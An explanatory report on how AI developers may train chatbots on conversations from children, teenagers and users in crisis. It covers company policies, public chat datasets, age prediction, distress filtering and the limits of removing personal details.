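# Training AI Models on the Conversations of Children and Vulnerable Users

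## Who the protected users are and how a chatbot is trained

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Character.AI runs on a language model, a program that computes which text is likely to come next. Developers train these models on very large collections of text, some of which now comes from the chatbots' own users. In late 2025, six large American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) were training on their customers' conversations by default, according to Stanford University's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations*. Chatbot users include children and adults in crisis.

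People tell chatbots things they would never put on a public web page. In *Safeguarding Data Privacy and Well-Being for AI Chatbot Users*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, King (2025) argued that the back-and-forth of a chat draws out health worries and other intimate details, and that chats reveal more about a person's state of mind than web pages or advertising trackers do. The testimony gives no measurement for that comparison, though the claim is easy to believe. American health privacy law protects what a patient tells a doctor, but not the same words typed into a general-purpose chatbot.

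### Children, teenagers and vulnerable adults

In this report, a "protected user" is a child, a teenager or a vulnerable adult whose conversations call for special care. This is a working label, since the law has no single term for all these people and sets different age limits for different purposes.

In the United States, the most important age threshold is 13. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a 1998 federal law, gives parents a say over what online services collect from children under that age, but it doesn't cover children who are 13 or older.

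Article 8 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets the age at which a young person can consent, without a parent, to an online service's use of their data. The default is 16, and each member state may lower it as far as 13. Germany kept 16, France chose 15 and Sweden chose 13, so a 14-year-old could consent alone in Sweden but needed a parent in Germany. The Article 8 age applies only where a company relies on consent as its legal ground for using the data. The regulation sets no general age at which a person stops being a child.

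Eighteen is the usual age of majority, and companies also use it to sort their customers. Since August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company has placed users in a separate version of its chatbot if they give an age from 13 to 17 or its software estimates that they are under 18. That version has stricter limits on subjects such as self-harm and sexual content.

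Vulnerable adults are harder to define because the law has no single standard for vulnerability. The GDPR's preamble mentions "vulnerable natural persons" and gives children as its only example. The EU's AI Act forbids systems that exploit weaknesses arising from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. English social care law covers adults whose care needs leave them unable to protect themselves from abuse or neglect. None of these quite fits a man who is well in March and suicidal in April, yet his conversations are exactly the kind that raise the problem. The user's state while typing is what matters for training data. A company can collect a date of birth at sign-up but can't learn of a crisis that hasn't happened yet, so the conversation itself is often the only evidence of this kind of vulnerability.

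### How many people this concerns

Gallup surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries for a study published in November 2026. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who treated AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers could not tell whether lonely people turn to chatbots, whether chatbots change people's social lives, or whether something else explains both.

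An older American figure is more than twice as high. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026) cites a 2025 study by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, which found that over 70% of US teenagers turn to chatbots for companionship and half use AI companions regularly. The two studies covered different ages and probably counted different things as companionship. Geography doesn't explain the gap, because young people in the United States, Britain and Canada were the least interested in AI overall in Gallup's data, which ought to make the American figure lower.

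The Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025. It found that 64% used chatbots for any purpose and about three in ten used them every day. HispanicAd's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025) reprinted these figures. Neither Gallup nor Pew surveyed anyone under 13.

Most of this use is brief. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports OpenAI's October 2026 statement that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% chat for more than three hours straight. That average is reassuring about the typical teenager but much less so about training data, because someone who chats for three hours produces far more text than someone who stays for ten minutes. Heavy users therefore make up a larger share of the stored conversations than of the accounts.

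Even a small percentage of chatbot users in distress can be a large number of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15%, including some of the same people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so the Australian Psychological Society put the first group at 1.2 million people a week. By October 2026, the user base had grown to 1.2 billion, according to OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. The same share would now be 1.8 million people, although the share may well have changed.

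These are OpenAI's own estimates, and the company warned that small differences in method change them a lot. Suppose 15 in every 10,000 users show such signs. If the detection software finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users, it will report about 25 instead of 15. The count can also be too low, because a user who only hints at suicide gives no explicit sign.

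### One conversation and what the company stores

In a hypothetical case, a 12-year-old girl installs a companion chatbot, which people use for friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support. The sign-up screen asks for her date of birth, and she enters one that makes her 18. Over a few evenings, she tells the chatbot her full name, the name of her school and that she harms herself. The replies are warm. She taps the thumbs-up under one of them and comes back the next night.

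At 12 she is below every age line in American and European law. The company's records show an adult.

Those records are her chat log, the stored text of the conversation and the data attached to it. That data can include an email address, the false birth date, the type of phone, an internet address that reveals her rough location, the time of every message, the thumbs-up, and any reply she asked the chatbot to write again. The log may also include any photo or voice recording she sent, and King found that developers may train on uploaded files. Stanford University reported that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which all have many products, routinely merge chats with data from elsewhere, such as searches, purchases and social media activity. Deleting the girl's name from the text would leave nearly all of this in place.

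### The stages of training

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. Training happens in stages, and chat logs can be used at any of them. Outsiders usually can't tell which stage a company uses its customers' chats for. King described "little to no transparency" about how developers collect and process training data. The routes below are therefore ways chats could be used, not a record of what any particular company did.

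**Pretraining** is the first and by far the largest stage. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training program shifts the weights so that the token that really came next would have scored higher. The quantity to push down, for each token, is:

loss = −log p(next token | the tokens before it)

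Suppose the text "I go to" is followed by the name of the girl's school. A model that gave this name a one in a thousand chance has a loss of about 6.9, while a model that gave it a one in two chance has a loss of about 0.7. The program has no instruction to avoid learning to predict a school's name next to a confession of self-harm. Pretraining treats a chat log like any other document, so the model learns to predict every token in it, including the girl's sentences as well as the chatbot's. This leads to memorization, the storage of particular training text in the weights.

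A model fresh from pretraining continues text, so it may well follow a question with five more questions instead of an answer. **Fine-tuning** turns it into a chatbot. Developers train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, mostly conversations in which the replies look the way they want the chatbot's replies to look. The formula is the same, but developers commonly count the loss only on the chatbot's side of the conversation, so the model learns to imitate the reply and uses the girl's message as the cue for it. A developer could use her log whole, with the companion's original reply, or keep her message and have someone write a better answer. In 2025, OpenAI gave a group of more than 170 clinicians tasks that included writing ideal responses to mental health prompts. An expert's answer to a distressed child may teach a model very different habits from a companion character's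 answer, even when the child's message is word for word the same.

Examples only go so far, since nobody can write out a good reply to everything. So developers also train a **reward model**, a second model that scores answers. It learns from comparisons. A person sees two answers, A and B, to the same message and picks one, and the reward model adjusts its scores r until they predict such choices, usually by this rule:

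P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If two answers have equal scores, people should be equally likely to prefer either one. If answer A leads by two points, people should prefer it about 88% of the time. The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

At this stage, a developer can use the girl's message as a prompt for the model to practise on. The chat log can also supply judgements of the model's replies. Her thumbs-up marks one reply as good, and a developer could also count her return the next night in its favour. When her reactions are used this way, a 12-year-old who harms herself helps decide what counts as a good answer. Professional judges are imperfect too. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

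**Safety classifiers** are models, separate from the chatbot, that read a message or a whole conversation and return the probability that it belongs to some category, such as self-harm or sexual content. Similar software can estimate a user's age. Developers train classifiers on labeled examples, and the most realistic examples are real conversations. They run the finished classifier on live chats to bring up a crisis line or pass the conversation to a more cautious model. They can also run it on stored chats to keep some of them out of training. The need for realistic examples complicates any plan to discard all conversations like the girl's. Her log is among the most sensitive text the company holds, but classifiers could learn from such text to recognize other children like her.

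### Memory and lookup are not training

Training doesn't happen while the girl is typing, since a commercial chatbot's weights stay fixed in ordinary use. The model seems to follow the conversation because the software resends it the earlier messages with each new one.

Many chatbots also have a memory feature, which people easily mistake for learning. The software saves notes about a user ("has a dog, is nervous about exams") and adds them to the model's input when the user returns. Retrieval is similar. The software searches a store of documents or old chats and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. OpenAI's "safety summaries" seem to be a feature of this kind. When there are signs of danger, they carry relevant context from earlier conversations into later answers. Mental health experts advised on how long the model should keep considering that context.

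The practical difference is where the information is stored. If the companion greets the girl by name next week, the likely cause is a note in a database, which the company can delete. If a later model gives her name and school to a stranger, one possible cause is that they are in the model's weights, which contain no separate file about her that the company could delete. A company that trains on complete logs may also include the memory notes along with the messages.

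Her few evenings of conversation therefore raise three separate questions. The first is whether a stranger could get a model to repeat her name, her school or her sentences. The second is how her log might affect the model's behavior, since it could learn a way of answering unhappy children from the log without retaining any of her words. The third is whether the company used the log lawfully, given that she was 12 and had told the company she was 18.

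## How their conversations reach training data

A conversation can get from a company's database into a training set in several ways. The company may train on its own logs or pay contractors to turn some of them into training examples. It may also give logs to another business. Outsiders can copy chats that a user shared or a company leaked, and train on them. An opt-out setting applies to the company's own training, with exceptions, but doesn't affect copies that someone else already holds.

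### Training on the company's own users

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) closely read the terms of six large American developers and found that all six train on customers' chats by default. They collected 28 documents. They began with each company's main privacy policy as it stood in May 2025, followed its links, and opened an account with each chatbot to find the notices that users see. They sorted the passages by hand into categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law, and a second team member reviewed each person's work.

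This method can show what companies disclose but not what their engineers do. Amazon's written policies didn't mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot that Amazon could keep users' chats and use them to improve its AI models. Anthropic joined the list just before publication. Until autumn 2025, it had trained only on the chats of users who agreed to it. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) recorded the change of policy.

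King and colleagues also concluded, on weaker evidence, that four of the six companies appear to train on children's chats. Google's terms allowed training on the chats of 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI had no stated policy. The researchers reasoned that a company that admits teenagers and mentions no exception for them probably treats their chats like everyone else's. That inference is fair for Meta and OpenAI but weaker for Amazon, because Nova accepts users from age 13 according to the study's text but refuses them according to its summary table.

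A parent can link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's and then control some of the teenager's settings. One of these, "Improve the model for everyone", lets OpenAI train on the teenager's conversations. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists it as on by default. An earlier version of that page, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, listed it as off, so a parent who remembers the old page may count on a protection that a newly linked account doesn't have. The teenager can't change the setting while the accounts are linked, but either the parent or the teenager can unlink them at any time. The parent then gets a notice and loses control of the setting.

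OpenAI's parental controls page gives no default training setting for teenagers without a linked parent. Presumably they fall under the general rule in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, which allows training on consumer chats unless the user opts out. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, it announced break reminders, study tools and a ban on romantic language, but didn't mention training. The teen version may well give a distressed 15-year-old a safer answer, but its published terms don't prevent OpenAI from training its next model on the conversation.

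The six companies' rules for minors differ a good deal:

| Chatbot | Minors admitted | Training on their chats | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | From 13 | On by default if linked to a parent; otherwise probably the adult rule | Current help pages |
| Gemini (Google) | All ages, with a parent's permission under 13 | Ages 13 to 17 only if they turn it on; under 13 excluded | Google's statements in 2025 |
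| Meta AI | From 13 | Probably on by default | Inference by King and colleagues |
| Nova (Amazon) | Unclear | Probably on by default, if admitted | Inference by King and colleagues |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Some under 18 | Excluded for signed-in users under 18 | Policy in May 2025 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | None | None knowingly | Policy in 2025 |

Google's terms for children are among the more careful. In March 2025, Google saved Gemini activity by default only for adults, though users under 18 could turn saving on. Two months later, Android Authority reported, it opened Gemini to children under 13 if their parents enabled access, and promised not to train on the children's chats. Google also does not train its general models on chats from school accounts without permission.

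All of these protections depend on the company knowing the user's age. Anthropic admits only adults, but in 2025 it didn't verify age at sign-up. Since July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, it may ask users to confirm their age. Microsoft's exclusion covers "authenticated users", which leaves out anyone who isn't signed in. The 12-year-old who gave a false birth date would get the adult terms from any of these companies unless its software identified her as a child. The exclusions are based only on age, so a suicidal 40-year-old has the same default as any other adult.

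Some users can opt out, but King and colleagues point out that most people never change a default. They also object to the wording of OpenAI's switch, which asks users to improve the model "for everyone" and so makes refusal feel selfish. People often opt out late, too. OpenAI's opt-out covers only new conversations, so someone who finds the setting after a bad month has already supplied that month's conversations.

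The study doesn't cover companion apps. King and colleagues left out Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, because a larger company had hired away its leaders. The best evidence on chatbot training therefore excludes the kind of chatbot people are most likely to confide in. Character.AI's 2025 privacy policy listed model training as one use of the information it collected. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after months of talking to its characters, alleged in a 2024 lawsuit that the company had trained its models on minors' data. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the allegation was true. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, which limits new logs from declared minors but doesn't remove the old ones.

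Less is public about Replika, a companion that users name and befriend. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's owner, Luka, and opened a separate inquiry into how the company had trained the underlying model, so Luka's published terms probably had not settled that question.

### When an opt-out doesn't apply

Even if a user has opted out of training, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if she rates a reply in it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes much the same arrangement, in which Anthropic keeps the whole related conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's ID, and may use it for training.

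Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* of October 2026, when a user who has turned off the "Keep activity" setting sends feedback, Google also receives the user's last 24 hours of chats, including any files in them. Suppose a teenager tells Gemini at midnight that she has been cutting herself, then sends feedback the next afternoon about a wrong answer to her algebra homework. Google can also review the midnight chat and use it to develop its models.

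The notice also makes an exception for anonymised data. Gemini's settings don't control whether Google processes chats to create this data, which it may then use to improve its services. How well this protects users depends on how well the chats are anonymised. Names and account numbers are fairly easy to remove, but a story about one family in a small town can identify the person who told it even without them.

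Safety flags matter more for people in crisis. Anthropic's privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, lets the company use flagged conversations to improve its models even after a user opts out. The stated purposes are detecting harmful content, enforcing its policies and advancing safety research. The version that took effect in July 2026 kept this exception and the one for feedback. Anthropic's help page describes a narrower use, training models for its Safeguards team, which handles misuse.

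Safety classifiers need real messages from people in crisis, who may be unusually likely to opt out of training, so there is a good argument for using flagged conversations even when the user has opted out. But to the extent that self-harm triggers the flag, the users who lose their opt-out are disproportionately those with the most reason to want it. Anthropic doesn't publish how many conversations it flags, or how many of those concern self-harm rather than something like malware.

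Google's position is less clear. When "Keep activity" is off, Google still uses chats, with help from human reviewers, to protect its users and the public. Elsewhere in the notice, it lists updating safety classifiers as an example of protective work. But it also promises not to train its AI models on those chats unless the user sends feedback. A classifier is an AI model by most definitions, so the notice leaves open whether Google trains its safety classifiers on those chats.

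### People who turn chats into examples

Raw chat logs make poor training data because they contain the chatbot's bad answers as well as its good ones, so companies pay people to read some of them. Google's reviewers judge whether a Gemini reply was low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest a better one. Google uses these suggestions to help improve its models' responses.

OpenAI allows authorized staff and outside service providers to read chats to improve its models, unless the user has opted out. It also sends selected portions to contractors to label. People also read chats for other purposes. For example, trained reviewers check signs of serious self-harm before OpenAI alerts a linked parent, but this review alone doesn't make a chat training data.

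Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to contractors, but a girl who typed her full name and school can still be identified from the text. According to King and colleagues, reporters who interviewed contractors reviewing chats for Meta learned that these workers routinely saw identifying details, and the reporters were able to identify at least one user from the text of a chat.

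Disconnecting a chat from the user's account hides her identity from the contractor, but it also prevents the company from finding the chat when she wants it deleted. If a user deletes her Gemini history, the chats that people have reviewed stay with Google for up to three years. Google says this is because they are no longer connected to her account. OpenAI deletes cleared chats within 30 days, but it also makes an exception for chats it has already de-identified and separated from the account.

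### Chats that get out

Some conversations reach the open web because a user wanted to show them to a friend. ChatGPT lets people create a link to a conversation, and for a time OpenAI let search engines index some of these pages. Users had to tick a box to make a chat discoverable, but many seem not to have understood what the box did. Fast Company found nearly 4,500 such chats through Google in July 2025, some about trauma and mental health. OpenAI withdrew the option after a backlash. King and colleagues found that Amazon also posted shared Nova chats for indexing, with the user's name removed.

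Once a chat is on a public page, anyone can copy it with a crawler, a program that collects web pages in bulk. Developers use crawlers to gather text for pretraining. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists openly accessible pages, forums and posts among the company's sources, with filters meant to reduce personal information. A chat shared from a rival's product seems to fit that description. Opting out of training with the company that ran the chatbot doesn't bind another company that finds the page. Deleting the link later prevents new copies but doesn't remove existing ones.

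In March 2023, a group of university researchers released Vicuna, a chatbot made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA model on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their ChatGPT exchanges. Those users had chosen to publish their conversations, but not necessarily to have them used to train a model.

Conversations can also leak without the user choosing to share them. In January 2026, Wired reported that two security researchers had been able to read more than 50,000 chat transcripts from Bondu, an AI-equipped stuffed toy for young children, because the company's web portal let in anyone with a Gmail account. Bondu fixed the flaw quickly and said it had found no sign that anyone else had got in. There is no evidence that the transcripts ended up in any training set, but the case shows that there are many chat logs from children far too young for ChatGPT and that a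 single mistake can expose all of them.

### Published collections

Researchers outside the big companies also need real conversations, and several groups have collected and released them for download. None of the three best-known collections recorded users' ages.

WildChat (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gave users free access to ChatGPT through a public web page in return for permission to collect and publish their chats, and gathered a million conversations. Users needed no account. The published records include each user's country and state and a scrambled version of their IP address, which makes it possible to link one person's conversations without knowing who the person is.

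**LMSYS-Chat-1M** (Zheng and colleagues, 2023) contains another million conversations, with 25 different models, from about 210,000 IP addresses. The group behind Vicuna collected them between April and August 2023 from its demonstration site and from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models. Visitors accepted terms that allowed the release. The researchers kept unsafe conversations in the dataset so that it could be used to study safety.

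**PIPPA** (Gosling, Dale and Zheng, 2023) is smaller, at about 26,000 conversations, and more relevant to companion chatbots. Character.AI users donated their own role-play logs through a browser script. The project grew out of a hobbyist community that wanted to build an open alternative to Character.AI, so the logs were meant for training from the start.

PIPPA, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M probably all contain minors' conversations, though nobody can say how many. PIPPA is the most likely to, because Character.AI accepted users as young as 13 when the donors were using it. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M carry labels from OpenAI's moderation software, including one for sexual content involving minors. That label is based on the content of a text rather than its author's age, so it would flag an adult's fiction about child sexual abuse but not a 14-year-old's request for help with panic attacks.

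The researchers used software to remove some personal details, but this kind of software misses others. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah et al., 2024) found personal information in WildChat in places where a filter might miss it, such as text that users had pasted in for translation. This can expose people who never used the chatbot, such as a child named in a letter that a parent wanted translated.

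Zheng and colleagues trained a chatbot and a moderation model on parts of LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the Allen Institute for AI used 100,000 WildChat conversations to fine-tune its Tülu 3 models. The only control on this use is the agreement each user clicked through. A 13-year-old can accept it as easily as an adult. If she regrets it a year later, the researchers can correct their own copy of the data but not the thousands of copies that others have downloaded.

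### Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai

A service that people trust can also pass their conversations to a business they have never heard of. Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteers answer text messages from people in distress, many of them teenagers. In 2018 it spun off a company, Loris.ai, to sell customer-service software, which was meant to help companies' staff deal with angry customers by using lessons from calming people in crisis. The charity gave Loris data from its conversations, owned part of the company and was to receive a share of its revenue. For at least a year and a half, the two had the same chief executive.

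Alexandra Levine of Politico reported the arrangement in *Suicide hotline shares data with for-profit spinoff, raising ethical questions* (January 2022). The charity defended itself by saying that it had been open about the relationship, had stripped the data of anything that could identify a texter, and had linked to its terms in its first reply to each texter. It also said that Loris had not accessed any data since the start of 2020. danah boyd, a technology researcher on the charity's board, explained in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022) that the board had hoped the company would help pay for a service that could not keep up with demand.

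Critics objected to the consent, because a person who texts a helpline while thinking about suicide is in no state to read terms of service and must accept them to get help. This objection did not depend on anyone having been identified. On January 31, three days after the article, Crisis Text Line ended the sharing and asked Loris to delete the data it had received. boyd wrote that the board had been wrong to share it.

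I find no reason to doubt the charity's motives, but its defence doesn't address the objection that texters didn't write for customer service purposes. Anonymising their messages only protects them from exposure. Deleting the transcripts doesn't undo any software Loris had already built with them.

The South Korean company Scatter Lab built a chatbot from private messages that people had submitted to its relationship-advice app. Large developers mostly reuse data from their own services. King and colleagues read Meta's policies as allowing training on posts, photos and captions from its social networks, but not on private messages.

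### The missing numbers

No large developer appears to publish what share of its training data comes from minors or people in crisis. The policies that King and colleagues read don't make clear whether companies train on saved memories as well as chats, or when they separate a chat from its user's identity. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers to describe their training data, but only in high-level summaries, and the researchers expected little from it.

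A company could publish better information without exposing anyone by counting the conversations in each training set that came from accounts with a stated age under 18 or from accounts its age-prediction software had classed as under 18. The 12-year-old's conversation would still be counted as an adult's unless the software had detected that her stated birth date was false.

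## Finding and removing these conversations before training

A developer that wants to keep protected users' conversations out of training must first find them. It can check the age on the account, estimate age from behaviour, and search each conversation for signs of distress. It can then strip names and other identifying details from the conversations it keeps. The order matters because software that blanks out "I'm 12" before the company has looked for children removes the clearest evidence of age in the text. No large developer appears to publish its full sequence of steps.

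### Declared age

A filter based on birth dates is reliable only for children who give their real ones, and children have a reason to lie because ChatGPT turns away 12-year-olds and Claude turns away 16-year-olds. A ten-year-old who claims to be 13 will be 18 in the company's records when she is 15, and the filter will then treat her conversations as an adult's.

Some children reveal their age later, in conversation. If a Claude user mentions being under 18, Anthropic's classifiers flag the account for review, and the company disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. In late 2025 it was also developing a classifier for subtler signs that a user is under 18. Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude in March and found that age checks within a conversation appeared inconsistently and that testers could avoid them by opening a new chat.

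### Age prediction

Age prediction is meant to identify children who don't reveal that they are children. OpenAI began rolling out its system for ChatGPT in January 2026. The system considers how long an account has existed, when its owner is usually active, how use changes over time and what age the user stated, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a user talks about. Each signal is weak evidence alone, since many adults also ask about school subjects or use ChatGPT in the afternoon. The system combines the signals into an estimate, presumably a probability, and uses a threshold to label the user as under 18 or not. OpenAI doesn't publish the threshold, but it defaults to the under-18 version when it is unsure.

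Two of these signals work against the 12-year-old with the false birth date. The date is one of the inputs, so the lie that got her past the first filter also makes the second more likely to be wrong. After only a few evenings, the software also has little other evidence of her age, although OpenAI's fallback may help her there. Even a correct label wouldn't distinguish her from a 17-year-old.

Adults whom the software mistakes for teenagers can prove their age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie or an identity document. OpenAI then stops running age prediction on the account, so a 16-year-old who passes for an adult in the selfie would escape the filter permanently.

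Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 10 million of them minors, and its classifier flags 90% of the minors and, by mistake, 5% of the adults. It flags 9 million minors and 4.5 million adults, so a third of the flagged accounts belong to adults. If the company drops every flagged account from training, 86.5 million accounts remain, and 1 million of them, about 1.2%, belong to minors.

The company could lower the threshold. If the classifier then caught 97% of minors but flagged 20% of adults, only 300,000 minors would remain, about 0.4% of the pool. Leaving everyone flagged out of training would lose the company some text, but moving them all into the teen version would badly hurt the business, because 18 million of them would be adults. So a company could run one classifier with two thresholds, a low one for leaving chats out of training and a higher one for moving people into the teen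 version. OpenAI describes only the decision about who gets the teen version.

Real error rates are scarce. OpenAI conceded in its September 2025 plan for the system that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle to predict age, and its January 2026 announcement gave no error rate either. The best-known figure comes from The Wall Street Journal, which reported in March 2026 that the system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* and The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* both repeat the Journal's figure without independently confirming it. OpenAI replied that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be foolproof.

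Both outlets reported that ChatGPT has about 100 million users under 18 each week. If the 12% error rate applied to all of them, 12 million minors would be misclassified as adults. Fewer probably got the adult version, because teenagers who state their real age get the teen version whatever the software estimates. But the error rate could be higher than 12% among minors who lie about their age, if OpenAI measured it on minors whose ages it already knew.

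There is no published rate for the opposite error, classifying adults as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults were getting stuck in teen mode and that some felt the age check invaded their privacy. These complaints don't show how often the error happens, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation above for ChatGPT.

The minors whom the software misses are unlikely to be a random sample. A 15-year-old who writes at two in the morning about a parent's drinking is probably harder to distinguish from an adult than one who asks about fractions, so the missed conversations may well be more sensitive than average.

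### Chats stored before an account changes category

OpenAI's age prediction for an account can change after months of use. If it changes from adult to teen, OpenAI moves the account into the teen version, emails the user and offers an age check. Its help page doesn't mention any effect on training, including what happens to conversations already stored as an adult's, and refers users to the separate "Improve the model for everyone" setting.

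ConductAtlas' *Age Restriction and Children's Data* records a stronger promise in Anthropic's privacy policy, to delete a minor's personal data once the company becomes aware of it. By then, a copy may already be in a training set, and deleting the original chat log doesn't remove it. Someone has to find and delete the copy separately. If a company has unlinked chats from accounts, as Google does before human review, it can't use an account's corrected age to find the copy.

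A waiting period would help. A company could hold back every new account's chats for, say, three months, so that its estimate of the user's age could settle before it trained on them.

### Distress

Distress, unlike age, can come and go within one conversation, so a filter has to check the messages instead of labelling the account. Developers often have no medical record to consult either. The nonprofit Partnership on AI (2026) notes that many people who use chatbots for mental health support are undiagnosed or have never been in treatment.

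The safety classifiers that companies run on live chats could also search stored chats for conversations with children and vulnerable users. Anthropic's classifier for Claude.ai flags fiction about suicide as well as possible suicidal thoughts, so a flag doesn't mean the user is in danger.

The false alarms that can distort OpenAI's weekly estimates also matter when filtering training data. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, or 500 in every million. If a classifier found 450 of those 500 and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the other messages (both figures are again invented), it would flag about 5,450 messages, and more than nine in ten would be false alarms. OpenAI accepts some false alarms in order to find a useful share of the real cases.

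Losing about half a percent of the messages hardly matters for a training filter, but the messages it flags by mistake will tend to be short stories, nursing essays and questions from worried friends. A model trained without such examples may answer worried friends badly.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the live systems miss. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, ran more than 4,000 prompts through ChatGPT before and after the teen version appeared. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported in October 2026 that testers received no parental alerts when they explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old and spent 15 minutes talking about harming herself.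 Other sessions lasted 30 minutes and an hour.

That is alarming for a parent who relies on the alerts, but it doesn't measure the classifier's accuracy. The classifier may have missed the messages, or it may have detected them but a high threshold or one of OpenAI's human reviewers stopped the alert.

Context also disappears between chats. Common Sense Media's testers showed signs of suicidal thinking in one Claude chat, opened a new one, and could still get detailed information about harmful substances. A training filter that judged each chat separately would drop the first and keep the second, which looks like idle curiosity on its own.

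The filter also creates new sensitive data. To sort conversations by distress, a company has to infer something about its users' mental health, and European law gives health data special protection. If the company stores the results by account, it has made a list of people who may be suicidal, which a thief could use without reading any of their messages. The company can avoid this by dropping the conversation and keeping no label, but then it can't easily show an auditor what the filter removed or check what it missed.

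### Removing personal details

Chats that pass these filters can still contain names and addresses. King and colleagues point out that American state privacy laws may not clearly require developers to remove personal details from chats before training on them. Developers that do remove them use software that looks for set patterns, such as the layout of a phone number, or a trained model that tags names, places and organisations. The software then deletes or masks the details it finds.

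The WildChat conversations had already been through one tool for detecting personal details before release. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) ran a second detector, from Microsoft's Azure service, on a sample. It flagged personal details in more than 70% of the queries, including a real passport number. The 70% overstates the danger somewhat, because the detector counts organisations and the names of invented characters, and it sometimes mistakes computer code for a web address. Still, the first tool had plainly missed a lot, especially details in unusual formats.

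Their second finding matters more for protected users. Almost 15% of the queries touched on a sensitive topic that standard detectors don't cover, such as drug use or sexual preferences. One user wrote about feeling lonely while their parents were divorcing. The message contains no name, number or address, so a standard detector would remove nothing from it.

Together, such details can identify someone. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A False Sense of Privacy* by simulating an attacker who has the cleaned dataset and knows three facts about a person, worded differently from the original text. Their software searches for the records that best match each fact and picks the one with the most matches. A language model then compares that record with the person's original text, claim by claim, to measure how much the attacker would learn.

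The results for WildChat were:

| Treatment of the conversations | Correct record found | Information still recoverable | Coherence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 85% | 4.1 |
| Azure's tool for removing personal details | 82% | 74% | 3.6 |
| Three rounds of guessing and rewriting by GPT-4o | 65% | 54% | 3.5 |
| New conversations from a model trained on the originals | Not applicable | 17% | 3.3 |

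The study's headline figure is the 74% that the attack still recovers after the Azure tool processes the text. On the same scale, the attack recovers only 85% from untouched text (first row), so the commercial tool lowered recovery by 11 percentage points. In the third row, GPT-4o repeatedly guesses details such as the writer's age and job, then rewrites the text to prevent the guess. This works better than the Azure tool, but only for the kinds of information on GPT-4o's list.

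Suppose the girl had also mentioned her swimming team, a new stepbrother and a broken wrist. Even if software blanked out her name and school, a classmate who knew those three things might still find her record and learn that she harms herself.

The synthetic conversations in the last row leaked far less, but their mix of subjects drifted from that of the originals. When the researchers added differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result, coherence fell below 2. They used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and a current model would surely write better. The researchers also assumed that the attacker holds the dataset. This fits a leak, a contractor or a public release, but the experiment doesn't measure what a stranger could extract from a trained model.

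### The case for keeping some of these conversations

Excluding every conversation from a child or a person in crisis would protect those people, but it might also make chatbots less safe for them. Teenagers may write about self-harm differently from adults, by joking, using slang, or mentioning it in a question about homework. If a company discards those conversations, its software will learn to recognize distress mostly from adults who describe it plainly, and it may miss distress in children. A company also can't find out that its age filter misses 12% of minors unless it has some accounts that it knows belong to minors.

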